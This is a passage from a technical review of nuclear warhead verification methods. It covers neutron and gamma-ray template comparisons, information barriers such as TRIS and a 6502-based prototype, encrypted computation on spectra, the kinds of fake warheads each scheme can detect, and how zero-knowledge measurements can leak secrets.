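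The researchers left out 3 September because the generator was unstable. The on-resonance rate for the same enriched foil rose from 0.46 to 0.55 within the day. The ratio would cancel such a change if the circuit counted both windows at once, but it has only one gate and counts them one after the other, so the source can drift in between. The researchers used a digitizer to track the total neutron rate and corrected that day's ratios to 0.382 and 0.465. Since the circuit was meant to replace the digitizer, they propose using a second analog channel instead.

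Excluding a day's data did not create the result. Pooling all seven uncorrected runs gives a difference of about 6.7σ, slightly more than the published figure. The excluded day alone gives only about 3σ, which shows how much an unstable source can weaken a single inspection.

The 6σ difference was also between two items near the extremes of enrichment. Kowitt and colleagues expect a fake of intermediate enrichment to give an intermediate ratio, which would be harder to distinguish from that of the genuine item. If the ratio fell halfway between the two, the difference would be 3σ at the same precision, and restoring 6σ would take about four times as much counting. The four published runs already took more than four hours in total.

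Real components would be thicker than these foils. Once a component removes 99.9% of the neutrons at the centre of a dip, doubling its thickness can't remove more than another 0.1%, so a window there barely responds to the amount of material. A window at the edge of the dip, where absorption is weaker, still does. In a separate test on a 1 mm tungsten plate, the researchers moved a narrow window across a resonance in steps, and the circuit traced the same shape as an eight-hour digital recording. Measurement time increases roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Each step also gives the inspector another piece of the spectrum that the circuit was supposed to withhold, so secrecy depends more on the foil.

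Kowitt and colleagues have not tested the circuit on plutonium, which was unavailable for the experiment. Plutonium's resonances lie in the same energy range, and Zalavadia and colleagues saw them with much the same apparatus and a digitizer, so moving the windows may be enough. But that group also found that a simple measure based on selected regions of the spectrum was less reliable than fitting all of it, because the counts were low and the source was far from ideal. Two windows may have sufficed for the uranium foils because comparing an item with a reference can work with poorer data than measuring enrichment absolutely. No one has tested the circuit on a geometric fake either. An item with a complicated shape would distort the spectrum, and the parties might have to choose a different off-resonance window.

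### Destroying all but two copies

Simple parts are useful only if somebody checks them, so Kowitt and colleagues use a procedure from Engel and Danagoulian. The inspector supplies n copies of the instrument, and the host picks n − 2 to take apart, looking for anything that could record or transmit more than the agreed counts. The two sides then use the remaining two interchangeably.

Suppose the inspector has rigged two copies and hopes that the host spares both. The host can choose the two survivors in n(n − 1)/2 ways, and only one of these suits the inspector, so the tampering escapes notice with a probability of

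2 / [n(n − 1)].

For ten copies that is 2/90, or about 2%. For twenty it is about 0.5%.

This figure holds only for an inspector who rigs exactly two copies, though Kowitt and colleagues present it as a general limit on undetected tampering. An inspector who rigs just one of n copies escapes detection if that copy is one of the two spared, which has a probability of 2/n. That is 20% for ten copies, and lowering it to the same 2% would take ninety. Whether one rigged copy would be enough depends on the attack. It would handle only some of the measurements, and a false reading might stand out against the other copy's, but a hidden recorder would work in a single copy. With ten copies, the host could halve the risk to 10% by sparing only one, but would then have no second instrument for comparison.

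The check also assumes that the host would recognise a rigged copy when taking it apart. That is plausible for a transistor a few millimetres across but much less so for a modern chip. Kowitt and colleagues do not claim that their circuit is immune to tampering, since someone could still substitute a doctored part in the factory or in transit. Their design covers only the processing board. The detector, its high-voltage supply, the cables and the connection to the neutron generator also need checking, and the researchers leave the rules for that to later work.

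## Can electronics or encrypted computation do the comparison instead?

Kowitt and colleagues made their equipment easier to trust by leaving out the computer. Other groups have kept one, because a computer can compare whole spectra in minutes using only the gamma rays that a warhead emits on its own. Their difficulty is getting the host and the inspector to trust the same machine.

The United States already does this domestically. Since 1994 its Pantex plant has used a portable instrument to confirm the identity of plutonium pits in closed containers (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, 2001). The instrument records a gamma-ray spectrum, the number of gamma rays at each energy, and compares it with a template for that type of pit. In 1997 Sandia National Laboratories demonstrated a version for arms control, but it ran on an ordinary laptop, which is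 hard to inspect. Between 1999 and 2001 Sandia built the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which puts the same method behind an information barrier.

### How TRIS compares two warheads

TRIS works as follows:

1. A sodium iodide crystal flashes when gamma rays hit it, and the brightness of each flash gives the energy. Welding rods containing thorium, built into the detector, supply gamma rays of known energy for calibration.
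2. A computer sorts the counts into 17 broad energy groups (16 in later descriptions) and subtracts the background.
3. For the reference item, the machine stores these few numbers and their uncertainties as the template.
4. For each inspected item, it repeats the measurement and calculates how far the two sets of numbers differ.

The measure of difference is the reduced chi-squared, which is roughly the average over all the groups of

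(M − T)² / σ²,

where M is the count for the inspected item, T the count in the template and σ the difference to be expected between two genuine items. If a group has 10,000 counts in the template and σ is 150, an inspected item with 10,300 counts scores 4 for that group. The item passes if the average is below 4.

This limit is generous. If σ is right, a genuine item should average about 1 and would reach 4 by chance less than once in a million measurements. A fake could differ by almost 2σ in every group and still pass. The strictness of the test depends heavily on how σ is set, because σ includes an allowance for innocent differences between warheads of one type as well as random variation in the counts. Seager's 2007 slides, *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, list allowances from 1% to 30%, depending on the energy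 group, and omit two groups.

Yan and Glaser report in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that TRIS reliably identified various types of weapons and components in tests at Pantex. Tewell (2014) reports in *Template Measurement Approach* that the instruments in a Pantex demonstration, which included TRIS's predecessor, clearly distinguished different types, but that identifying an individual item was very difficult. This limit is acceptable for a treaty that only needs to confirm a warhead's type. Tewell adds that measurements on a large number of like and unlike items would be needed to find out how tight the tolerance could be.

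### Protecting the secret and the result

TRIS contains two computers. The "red" one handles the classified spectrum, and the "black" one runs the keypad and display. A steel plate separates them, and they communicate by flashing light through pinholes. Once a measurement begins, they exchange only code numbers, each of which calls up a fixed message on the display.

The inspector can check the machine by scanning its welded steel case, which takes about ten minutes. The crystal pattern in the welds identifies the case, and the scan also reveals holes that someone has drilled and filled.

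The inspector checks the program by typing in a number, which the machine combines with all its software to calculate a short code called a hash. An identical machine with software known to be correct must produce the same code from the same number. Because the inspector can choose a new number each time, a rigged machine can't store the right code in advance. But it could keep a copy of the approved software in hidden memory and calculate the code from that.

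To protect the template, the machine signs it digitally with a secret key made from random numbers that the host and the inspector each supply. The key disappears when the power goes off. Neither side can work out the key from its own numbers, so the host can't secretly replace the template with one that matches a fake warhead.

*Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, by Weber, Strother and colleagues, describes two gaps in the first TRIS. The unit that recorded the spectrum was outside the protected case, and a programmable chip inside held data that the software check did not cover. Sandia is still improving the design. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, by Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024), describes a version that puts the two computers in separate cases and lines up the circuit boards so that inspectors can X-ray them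 more easily.

### Why the host's own machine is hard to trust

Inspectors under earlier missile treaties brought their own radiation detectors. For warheads, Seager and colleagues consider protecting classified information the more important requirement and conclude that the host must supply the equipment.

That makes certification fairly easy. The host knows where every part came from, and the machine never leaves its custody, so any secret left in the memory stays with the host. The inspector has more trouble trusting the machine, because the host built it and has a reason to cheat. Philippe and colleagues point out that the inspector must also do important checks on the host's premises, perhaps with the host's tools. The host could tamper with a chip during design, manufacture, assembly or shipping, and the inspector generally can't open the machine after a classified measurement. Glaser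 told Princeton University (2019) that a host in that position "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

In 2007, Britain and Norway began a joint project to design the equipment. According to Kütt and Glaser's *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), it was the first such effort between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. The British-Norwegian barrier checks agreed attributes and needs no template. The first prototype confirmed the presence of cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for weapon material. The team designed the second to measure the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 and show whether it met a declared threshold. They built the hardware in modules around a small commercial processor and published the software and circuit diagrams.

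Anyone can study that design, but published diagrams don't prove that a particular processor was built the way its maker says. The trials also used a mock bomb called Odin, which contained cobalt-60 and sodium-22, so the partners could test the procedures without handling secret information.

Britain and the United States have tested techniques on real warheads and components. They could do so because a 1958 agreement lets them share classified weapons information, so a failed barrier would not have caused a security breach (NNSA, 2017). NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, says the tests give very high confidence about which techniques are viable. But they don't show how two states that distrust each other would accept the same machine. Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that, after thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated a system that satisfied both sides at once.

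### A computer from the 1980s

Kütt and Glaser's own remedy is a computer so old and simple that little can be hidden in it. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II and many arcade games. It has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. One earlier American prototype ran Windows XP, and the Princeton group's previous barrier ran Linux on a chip about 900 times faster than the 6502.

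Old hardware has so little capacity that hiding a program in it would be very hard, and its makers could hardly have planted a flaw to defeat a warhead inspection that nobody had yet designed. The 6502 is also unusually well understood, because enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a copy from separate transistors.

The prototype, IBX II, is an Apple IIe with two added circuit cards and a sodium iodide detector. One card supplies the detector with high voltage and the other converts the detector's pulses into numbers. The software takes about 4,000 bytes. At 2,000 gamma rays a second, the rate Kütt and Glaser expect one metre from a warhead, the machine collects its standard 262,144 counts in two to three minutes. It merges them into twelve energy bins and scores the difference from the template much as TRIS does, but it adds the bins' scores instead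 of averaging them and uses the template count T in place of σ².

The test used two small cobalt-60 sources as the reference item and the same sources plus a weak caesium-137 source as the fake. The researchers measured each item 150 times, and the scores clearly separated the two. They set the limit at 100, which they call arbitrary. If the counts were spread evenly over the bins, an item whose bins were each 2% too high or too low would score about 105 and fail.

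This shows that a 1 MHz computer can do the comparison. It is weaker evidence that the method would catch a realistic fake, because the caesium added a new peak to the spectrum, a much more obvious change than swapping one plutonium isotope for another. IBX II stops after a fixed number of counts, while TRIS stops after a fixed time, so IBX II mainly compares the shapes of the two spectra. It would detect an item with the right spectrum but weaker radiation only indirectly, through the larger share of counts coming from the thorium rods around the detector.

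The processor's age also needs proof, because manufacturers still make the 6502 and a host could install a newly made chip containing extra circuitry. Kütt and Glaser suggest comparing the chip with the known circuit by X-ray microscopy, or finding a way to confirm its age. The two cards are new designs, and their purchased parts need checking as well.

The Apple also has to keep a secret template. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) proposes storing it as holes in punched cards. In TRIS, one signature covers the whole template, so the host can never show the inspector any part of it. With cards, the two sides could lay an agreed mask over the template to reveal, for example, the total count in one energy bin while hiding the rest. Each number revealed would narrow down what the item could be, and the host could reveal more as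 trust grew.

### A machine the inspector never gets back

Philippe and colleagues would let the inspector supply the machine and never have it back. Their version checks attributes and gives a single pass or fail:

1. The inspector brings the machine.
2. The host takes custody of it in front of the inspector and can run calibration tests.
3. The host measures the items with the inspector present, reads the results privately and commits to them, which means fixing them so that it can't change them later.
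4. The host becomes the owner of the machine and may test it in any way, including taking it apart.
5. Once satisfied that the machine was honest, the host releases the results.

The inspector can trust the electronics because the inspector's side built them. The host might supply simple parts such as the detector crystal, which the inspector can check afterwards. The host doesn't need to find every hidden circuit before the measurement, because the machine stays behind with anything it has recorded. Information could still leak through a radio signal, which a shielded enclosure would block, or through the pattern of passes and fails. A rigged machine could make that pattern reveal something else, such as whether an item contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. The host can check for this by repeating measurements and examining the software before releasing any results.

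The commitment is essential because the host sees the results first and could otherwise report a pass for a fake that had failed. Even with the commitment, the host could claim to have found a hidden transmitter and refuse to release the results. A treaty would need to say what happens then, perhaps by requiring the host to show the evidence or by treating a refusal as a failed inspection. Philippe and colleagues describe only the logic of the procedure and leave such rules open.

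Adapting the procedure to templates would take more work. The host keeps the machine and everything stored in it, so each round of inspections would use up a machine, and each new one would have to measure the reference item again. Even so, Philippe and colleagues think certifying the inspector's equipment may be easier than authenticating the host's.

### Computing on encrypted spectra

Homomorphic encryption can also hide data from the computer that processes it, by allowing calculations on encrypted numbers. In a toy version, a host with the secret numbers 12 and 30 adds 500 to the first and 700 to the second. The computer receives 512 and 730, adds them, and returns 1,242. The host subtracts 1,200 and gets the correct sum, 42, without the computer learning either secret number. Practical schemes can handle much more than addition, but each operation adds some noise to the encrypted numbers,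 and the computer has to clear it regularly or the result becomes unreadable.

Two researchers funded by the Romanian government applied encrypted computation to warhead comparison in 2023. Their scheme uses the resonances that MIT's photon beam detects, but has no encrypting foil. Eight detectors around the item record the photons as the beam scans 900 points, which produces 5.4 million numbers per item. A neural network processes the spectra of the reference item and the inspected item in the same way and scores how alike they are. An overseeing authority owns the network and receives only encrypted measurements.

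All the data came from simulations. The researchers trained and tested the network on 100 randomly generated objects, then checked it on variants of the simplified Soviet warhead that the MIT group also used. The encryption software could handle only small whole numbers (up to 7 bits), so the encrypted version was a much smaller network that used one detector at one point of the scan.

| Network | Test pairs | Correct answers |
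|---|---|---|
| Full network, data not encrypted | 32 | 93.8% |
| Small network, data not encrypted | 34 | 100% |
| Small network, encrypted data | the same 34, run 16 times | 93.4% |

The encrypted version accepted no fakes but rejected 22.5% of the genuine items. If those errors were independent, ten genuine warheads would have only about an 8% chance of all passing. The same network made no mistakes on the unencrypted data, so noise from the encryption probably caused the errors, and the researchers expect better results once the software can handle larger numbers. The encrypted test took about 350 hours on a single processor thread.

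The simulation was also easier than a real measurement because, to save computing time, its beam contained only photons at the resonance energies, unlike the real beam in MIT's experiment. The researchers also trained the network to ignore isotopic changes of less than 10%, which they assumed to be the limit of the method, so its perfect record against fakes does not apply to smaller changes.

As long as nobody breaks the encryption, the authority can calculate a score without learning the spectra. The encryption does not by itself prove that the authority ran the agreed network or that the spectra came from the object in the beam. The scheme assumes that nobody has tampered with anything between the measurement and the analysis, although the host owns the measuring equipment. A host could record the spectrum of a genuine warhead once and feed it in for every fake, and the encrypted calculation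 would still report a match. Perry (2025) accepts a similar limit for encrypted stockpile declarations in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, since they also depend on accurate underlying data.

The researchers leave the handling of encryption keys to later work. Whoever can decrypt the score can probably also decrypt the spectra. If only the host holds the key, the inspector needs proof that the host has reported the score truthfully. If the authority holds it, the authority can read the spectra.

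They also concede that a host with full access to the network could calculate a spectrum that fools it, but they argue that few such spectra would match any object the host could build. That is reasonable if the detector's data are genuine, but a host that can feed in its own data doesn't need to build the object.

Physically masking the measurement before it reaches any electronics would help with part of this. Hamel (2019), in *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates*, considers measuring each warhead together with a mixture of radioactive sources and other material, so the recorded spectrum is no longer sensitive but can still confirm a match. According to Kowitt and colleagues, researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have designed an interactive zero-knowledge protocol that combines deep learning with the physical encryption developed at MIT. If the mask hides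 enough, the inspector could open the detector and computer after the measurement to look for signs of tampering, which wouldn't be allowed if the equipment had recorded a bare warhead.

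## Which fakes can each test catch?

Even if both sides trust the equipment, a comparison catches a fake only when the fake changes the recorded signal. Vavrek and colleagues divide fakes into isotopic ones, in which the host withholds a valuable material, and geometric ones, which contain the right isotopes in the right amounts but in a form that would not work as a weapon. With a geometric fake, the host gives up the material but keeps the precisely made component.

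*Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, a 2023 paper on encrypted spectra, calls the first group "compositional". That name is better because many of the fakes researchers have tried replace one element with another, which is usually easier to detect than a change of isotope within one element. Some fakes fit neither group because researchers only removed material.

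| Scheme | What its signal registers | Fakes tried in simulation | Fakes tried on the bench | No published bench test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, 14 MeV image | How much of the beam each part of the item stops | Swapped element, missing segment | Mirrored pattern, block added, removed or swapped for another metal | Isotope swap, any nuclear material, a second angle |
| Princeton, fission neutrons | How readily the item fissions | Changed plutonium isotopes, changed uranium enrichment | Depleted uranium against non-nuclear materials | Enriched uranium, plutonium |
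| Sandia, rotating mask | Strength and layout of the item's own neutrons | Various source shapes | Plutonium ball turned on its side, rings of different size, weapon-like assemblies | A different neutron source of the same shape and strength |
| MIT, photon beam and foil | Amount of each chosen isotope along the beam | Plutonium swapped for uranium or another grade of plutonium | Uranium wholly or half replaced by another metal | Isotope swap within one element, geometric fake |
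| Slow neutrons | Amount of each resonant isotope along the beam | Another grade of plutonium, undersized pit | Stand-in metals in the wrong proportions, depleted for enriched uranium, one geometric fake | Swap between grades of plutonium |
| Gamma-ray template | Energies of the gamma rays that escape | Modelled warhead emissions | Different weapon types, an extra radioactive source | An object made to imitate the spectrum |

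None of these published experiments compared weapons-grade plutonium with another grade, although substituting another grade is a central threat in the MIT simulations. The evidence for detecting this swap consists of simulations, tests on other metals and measurements of plutonium without a reference item.

The gamma-ray row is the least settled. *Uniqueness, Reproducibility and Discrimination of Nuclear Warhead Gamma Signatures* (Fichtlscherer and Kütt, 2024) treats it as an open question whether a fake could reproduce a warhead's gamma rays, and presents several models of warhead emissions and a simulation framework to investigate it. TRIS's record of telling weapon types apart doesn't answer the question, because nobody designed one type of weapon to look like another.

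### Are fast neutrons blind to isotopes?

The sharpest technical dispute is over which substitutions the Princeton image can detect. Hecla and Danagoulian wrote in 2018 that fast neutrons scatter almost identically from most actinides, the heavy elements that include uranium and plutonium, so a host could replace one with another unnoticed. Vavrek and colleagues added that in some cases the image could not distinguish elements. Both papers promote rival methods, but Princeton accepts the point about isotopes.

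Swapping one isotope for another can change the image too little to detect. Suppose an item lets 40% of the neutrons through, and the host swaps in an isotope that stops neutrons 1% more effectively. With an Nmax of 5,000, the item's share of the bubbles falls from 2,000 to about 1,982. The total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 71, so the 18 missing bubbles are a quarter of a standard deviation. To raise that to five standard deviations, the inspector would need about 400 times as many neutrons at that pixel.

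The objection about elements is weaker. The group's simulations and its cube experiment both detected swaps between elements, though a single-cube swap was close to the detection limit. How clearly the image shows a swap depends on how differently the two materials stop neutrons.

Isotopes "can be more challenging" to tell apart in an image, according to *Two-Color Neutron Detection for Zero-Knowledge Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Yan, 2015). The Princeton paper proposes a "two-color" system that uses neutrons of around 100 keV to cause fission and counts only the faster neutrons that fission releases. In preliminary results, simulations with detector thresholds of 100 and 500 keV distinguished different materials well.

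Glaser and Goldston simulated a more demanding test the same year. A plain plutonium ball represented the genuine item, and the fake was a ball with 81.2% plutonium-239 instead of 93.7%. The genuine ball contributed about 1,540 bubbles per detector towards an Nmax of 10,000. If the signal fell in proportion to the plutonium-239, the fake would be about 205 bubbles short, or roughly two standard deviations. One detector would not be enough to identify the fake reliably, but ten with the same shortfall would together give more than six standard deviations.

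The high Nmax protects the host but makes fakes harder for the inspector to detect. Unlike an image, a fission measurement has no natural Nmax, because there is almost nothing to count without an item in the beam. The two sides therefore have to choose a number. The inspector knows that the item's count is below Nmax, so setting Nmax just above the true count would reveal that count. But random variation grows with Nmax. At an Nmax of 2,500, the same shortfall would be about four standard deviations per detector instead of two.

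The hardware has since advanced. Jeon, Gilson and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Experiment for Calibration with Uranium (Excalibur) Neutron Source*, report that 89% of the neutrons in the slowed beam have energies below 0.8 MeV. The detectors stand to one side, where steel bars shield them from stray source neutrons.

In *Fissile Isotope Detection as a Complement to Zero Knowledge Neutron Radiography* (2024), Jeon, Gilson and colleagues used that arrangement to compare depleted uranium with steel, aluminium, lead and polyethylene, using both fast and slowed neutrons. The uranium gave the strongest signal at fission energies, in good agreement with the calculations. This shows that the detectors can distinguish uranium from the other materials, but not yet that they can distinguish one kind of uranium from another. The group planned to test blocks enriched to 16% next.

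MIT's criticism therefore applies to the image when used alone. Princeton's reply is physically plausible, but its main experiment has not yet been done. A fission signal by itself cannot distinguish a small amount of a highly fissile material from a larger amount of a less fissile one, but the image limits how much material can be there, so a fake would have to match both measurements.

MIT's resonance method raises a similar but less serious concern, that some mixture of other elements could copy the pattern of a weapon isotope. Engel and Danagoulian found common elements with resonances close to individual plutonium lines, but every mixture they considered also produced lines that plutonium lacks, so a full spectrum should expose it. They say a systematic proof is still needed, and that it must allow for compact instruments, which blur neighbouring lines together. The concern is greater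 with the analog circuit of Kowitt and colleagues, which discards all but two windows of the spectrum. This keeps secrets from the inspector but also removes most of the lines that would reveal an imitation.

### Measuring from several angles

A single detector reading adds up everything along the beam, regardless of how it is arranged. An image gives more detail but still flattens the item's depth, so a host who knows the beam's direction only has to match the totals along it. With a second angle, the same object must match another set of totals, and a change that corrects one view tends to spoil the other. Vavrek and colleagues report, based on their group's 2016 analysis, that the complexity a geometric fake would need rises rapidly with the number of angles. Engel and Danagoulian cite the same analysis for their view that two or three random angles are enough.

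Their own bench test supports the principle. Seen head-on, their geometric fake passed, scoring 1,196 against the 1,216 or so expected by chance. At 45 degrees it scored 1,532 against an expected 1,225, and at 90 degrees 1,823 against 1,245, roughly 6 and 12 standard deviations above the expected values. The genuine cylinder passed at all three angles. A fake with the wrong mixture of metals had stood out far more in a measurement of the same length.

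This was one simple object, and the researchers fixed the three angles beforehand for convenience. Nobody has published a trial against a fake designed to pass when viewed from several angles. Both slow-neutron papers leave to later work a rigorous proof that only the genuine shape gives the right readings. Engel and Danagoulian note that rotating an object about its centre cannot reveal a difference that looks the same from every side, so they recommend that the inspector also move the object sideways by a random amount or turn it about a random point.

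Princeton's cube experiment is weaker evidence about detecting fakes than it seems. In the beam, its mirrored pattern is much like the genuine one turned back to front, so the experiment tested for a misplaced item as much as for a fake.

#### What the host must not know

The argument works only if the host has built the fake and sealed it in its container before learning the angles. This is easy to arrange in the MIT schemes because the encrypting foil doesn't have to be designed for a particular angle and only has to stay the same while both items are measured. The host should change the foil for each new angle, because an inspector who saw several views through the same foil could compare them and learn about the item's shape. Engel and Danagoulian suggest a stack of thin discs that the host can rearrange.

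Bubble detectors are harder to use because each preload has to complement the image from one particular angle. In the Princeton group's 2013 version, the inspector names the angles and the host then prepares the preloads. Philippe and colleagues reversed the order in 2016, so that the host prepares detectors for an agreed list of angles and energies and the inspector then chooses combinations from the list. This saves time during the visit, but a fake has to match only the views on the list, which the host knows in advance. A longer list is safer but takes more preparation. Ten items, twelve angles and two energies would require 240 sets of detectors, most of which the inspection might never use.

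The 2016 paper's odds also need care at this point. They assume only that each fake has at least one revealing combination of angle and energy. An inspector who works through the whole list is sure to include that combination. One who picks a single combination at random may miss it. In the extreme case where only one of 24 combinations reveals the fake, and β there is 0.1, the fake passes a random call with a probability of

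1 − (1 − 0.1)/24 ≈ 0.96.

Most fakes would presumably differ from the genuine item in many views, so the true figure would be much lower. But the number of calls an inspector needs depends on how many views reveal a well-made fake, which nobody has measured.

#### What each angle costs

Each angle requires a new measurement of every item, including the reference item, so the beam time is the number of angles × the number of items × the time for one measurement.

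| Scheme | One measurement | Three angles, one item and the reference | Three angles, nine items and the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow neutrons, large accelerator | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Photon beam, thick uranium model | 15–20 minutes | 1.5–2 hours | 7.5–10 hours |
| Photon beam, thick plutonium model | 5 hours | 30 hours | 6 days |
| Princeton cube experiment | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 20 hours |

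The photon times are projections for the proposed facility and exclude time lost to detector overload. The Princeton time covers ten four-minute exposures and excludes preloading. Using a second neutron energy would double that time, and rebuilding the source would add as much as an hour. Measuring a single item from three angles with the portable slow-neutron instruments would take most of a working day.

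Subtler fakes take longer to detect. Engel and Danagoulian simulated a pit slightly smaller than the genuine one and found that five minutes would be enough to detect it. Detecting a difference twenty times smaller would take 400 times as many neutrons. They estimate that moving closer to the source, doubling the beam current and counting for two hours would provide enough. The result also depends on the range of energies compared. When they compared the spectra up to 200 eV, a genuine pit would have scored as badly as the undersized one 1.5% of the time, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would have passed the fake. When they compared the spectra only up to 60 eV, a genuine pit would have scored that badly about once in 100 million tests. The parties would need to agree on the energy range before seeing any results.

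Extra angles also make false alarms more likely. If that rate is 5% at each angle, a genuine warhead would fail at least one of three tests 14% of the time.

### Fakes that no comparison can catch

Some fakes are too close to the genuine item to reject. Genuine warheads vary slightly, so every test needs a tolerance, and Engel and Danagoulian note that setting it properly requires classified production data. A host could hold back a little material from every item and stay within the tolerance each time. Pooling the results might expose this, since a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in each item becomes a shift of 6 standard errors in the average of 400 items. That works only if the equipment stays stable and the inspector knows the reference value much more precisely than a single measurement could establish it.

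A comparison also covers only the part in the beam. The slow-neutron scheme compares bare pits, so a host could present a genuine pit surrounded by anything that is not radioactive.

The most serious case is a set of identical fakes that includes the reference item. Philippe and colleagues exclude it by assuming that at least one of the n items is genuine. If all n are fakes with preloads to match, the inspector can assign the detectors in only one way, C(n, n) = 1, and the bound on the chance of escape becomes

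1/1 + β(1 − 1/1) = 1.

If every item is the same fake, adding rounds, angles or energies does not lower the chance that they pass, because the items really do match. *Zero-Knowlege Protocol for Nuclear Verification of Arms Reduction Treaties* (Goldston, 2024) describes a procedure in which the inspector selects some warheads from the host's deployed forces, the host selects others from storage, and the measurements have to show that all of them are identical. A match therefore confirms real warheads only if the ones the inspector picked are real. Vavrek and colleagues say that how to establish this is an open question outside the scope of their physics, and that answering it fully will take classified knowledge of how a country keeps custody of its stockpile.

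## Does the inspector really learn nothing?

Measuring at more angles and energies, and over more rounds, makes a fake warhead harder to hide, but it also gives the inspector more data. The host's design stays secret only if the inspector can learn nothing about it from that data, even after hundreds of inspections.

### Defining zero knowledge for a measurement

Philippe and colleagues adapted the cryptographic definition to physical measurements in 2015. Let X stand for the secret details of an object that has the property the host claims, and Y for everything the inspector observes. Radiation counts vary by chance, so Y is a probability distribution. A protocol is perfectly zero-knowledge if, for any two objects X and X′ that both have the property,

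distribution of Y given X = distribution of Y given X′.

A protocol is statistically zero-knowledge if the distribution of results the inspector sees is so close to one simulated without knowledge of the warhead's design that the inspector cannot tell them apart. An ideal bubble-detector measurement meets the stricter standard of perfect zero-knowledge, which requires the two distributions to be identical, because its totals follow the same Poisson distribution whatever the item contributes.

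A trusted information barrier with a red and a green light also qualifies as zero-knowledge. According to Philippe and colleagues, the barrier gives a single yes or no but needs a complicated machine, while bubble detectors are simple but produce many numbers, none of which may reveal a secret.

*Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2014) compares the real inspection with an imaginary one in which a trusted third party examines the objects and announces only whether they match. The protocol is zero-knowledge if someone who heard only the announcement could invent a record of the inspection that nobody could distinguish from the real one. If a test could distinguish them slightly, the protocol has only "ε-knowledge", where ε is the largest possible difference between a test's probability of accepting the real record and its probability of accepting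 the invented one.

They proved that the 2012 marble protocol belongs to this weaker class, with ε = n/N, where n is the most marbles a bag can hold and N is the range of Alice's random numbers. In the earlier example, ε is 100/10,000, or 1%. The leak grows with repetition. After about 10,000 rounds with the same bag of 37 marbles, the lowest total Bob had seen would be very close to 38, and he could work out how many marbles the bag held.

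In the repair, Alice prepares a second pair of buckets alongside each pair, with N more marbles in every bucket, and keeps whichever pair ends up with totals between N and 2N. Every total in that range is then equally likely, whatever the bag holds. But if Bob has to accept bags that differ by a few marbles, as an inspector must accept small variations between genuine warheads, he can still work out the exact difference from his two counts.

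These proofs apply only to a listed set of physical operations, and only to inspectors who want to avoid being caught. In the Princeton scheme, for example, the inspector may count bubbles but may not measure how radioactive the neutrons have made the detectors. The preload's radioactivity would have had longer to fade than the inspection's, so such a measurement might show how much each contributed.

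### What the Sandia panel objected to

In 2014, Marleau and colleagues, the Sandia-led panel that praised the inspector's late choice of detectors, also concluded that the Princeton scheme was not quite a zero-knowledge protocol in the cryptographic sense. Because a preload is the inverse of a template, they classed the measurement as template matching with a physical information barrier. The late choice was the part that most resembled cryptography, though Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues note in a later conference paper, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, that others had already suggested choosing items or instruments at random.

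In a typical cryptographic proof, Alice shows that she knows something, such as the factors of a large number, by answering challenges that she could not keep answering otherwise. In a warhead inspection, a host that passes every round has shown only that its items are alike, which is why the panel wanted an accepted reference item among them. A failed measurement may also be due to chance, whereas a wrong answer in cryptography proves that Alice is cheating. The panel suggested that a host, unlike Alice, might fail a test on purpose, as a threat or to keep others uncertain.

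Bob cannot use a record of the exchange to convince anyone else, because he could have made it up. An inspector's bubble counts have the same limitation, since anyone can generate random numbers with a mean of 5,000. This protects the host, but it also makes the records worthless as evidence to a third government, which may want proof that the two parties are not colluding.

Part of this dispute is about definitions. The Princeton group claims to show that items match, and for that claim an ideal measurement meets Philippe and colleagues' definition. The panel's practical worry was more serious because real measurements are not ideal.

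### How an honest host can leak secrets

In 2014 Glaser and Goldston reported calculations in which the method distinguished fakes well "while revealing zero information". The zero-information claim holds if the dose, the alignment and the preloads are exactly right.

If the neutron generator delivers 10% too few neutrons, a detector with a preload of 1,800 bubbles that should gain 3,200 from a genuine item gains only 2,880, and its total is 4,680 instead of 5,000. A detector with a preload of 4,000 that should gain 1,000 ends at 4,900. Each shortfall is a tenth of what the item should have contributed, so together the detectors show a faint image of the warhead. If the generator failed completely, the inspector would see the whole preload.

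A misaligned item reveals its outline. If the item stands slightly to one side, wherever a dense part meets a thin one, the detectors on one side of the boundary show too many bubbles and those on the other side show too few. Large detectors blur small shifts, but bubbles stay where they form, so their positions inside a tube could reveal a shift much smaller than the tube.

Any failed match also exposes part of the preload. Letting inspectors see the result but not keep it would not help much, because the panel treated seeing a secret as the same as receiving it.

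Errors too small to fail a test can also add up. Suppose one detector always reads 1% high at an Nmax of 1,191, the total in the Princeton cube experiment. The excess is about 12 bubbles and the random variation about 35, so one measurement reveals nothing. Averaging m measurements divides the random variation by √m, and the excess reaches three standard deviations when

m = 9 × 1,191 / 11.91² ≈ 76.

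The warheads are supposed to be identical, so the inspector can combine results from different ones. A treaty covering a hundred warheads of one type would supply enough data in one round at one angle. With 367 detectors, about one would deviate by three standard deviations by chance, so a careful inspector might wait for a deviation of five, which takes 210 measurements.

An error of 1% is realistic. In the 2016 experiment, Philippe and colleagues used an approximation that made the preloads wrong by up to 2%. For a preload of half Nmax, that is up to 1% of the total. If the percentage error were the same at every detector, the average error would be proportional to the preload, and after enough inspections the inspector would have a scaled-down copy of the preload.

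The host's measurement of the reference item can cause the same trouble. If the host bases every preload on a single image in which a detector recorded 600 bubbles, the random error in that image, typically about 24 bubbles, recurs in every total and reaches three standard deviations after 18 inspections. If the host averaged 100 images instead, it would take about 1,800 inspections.

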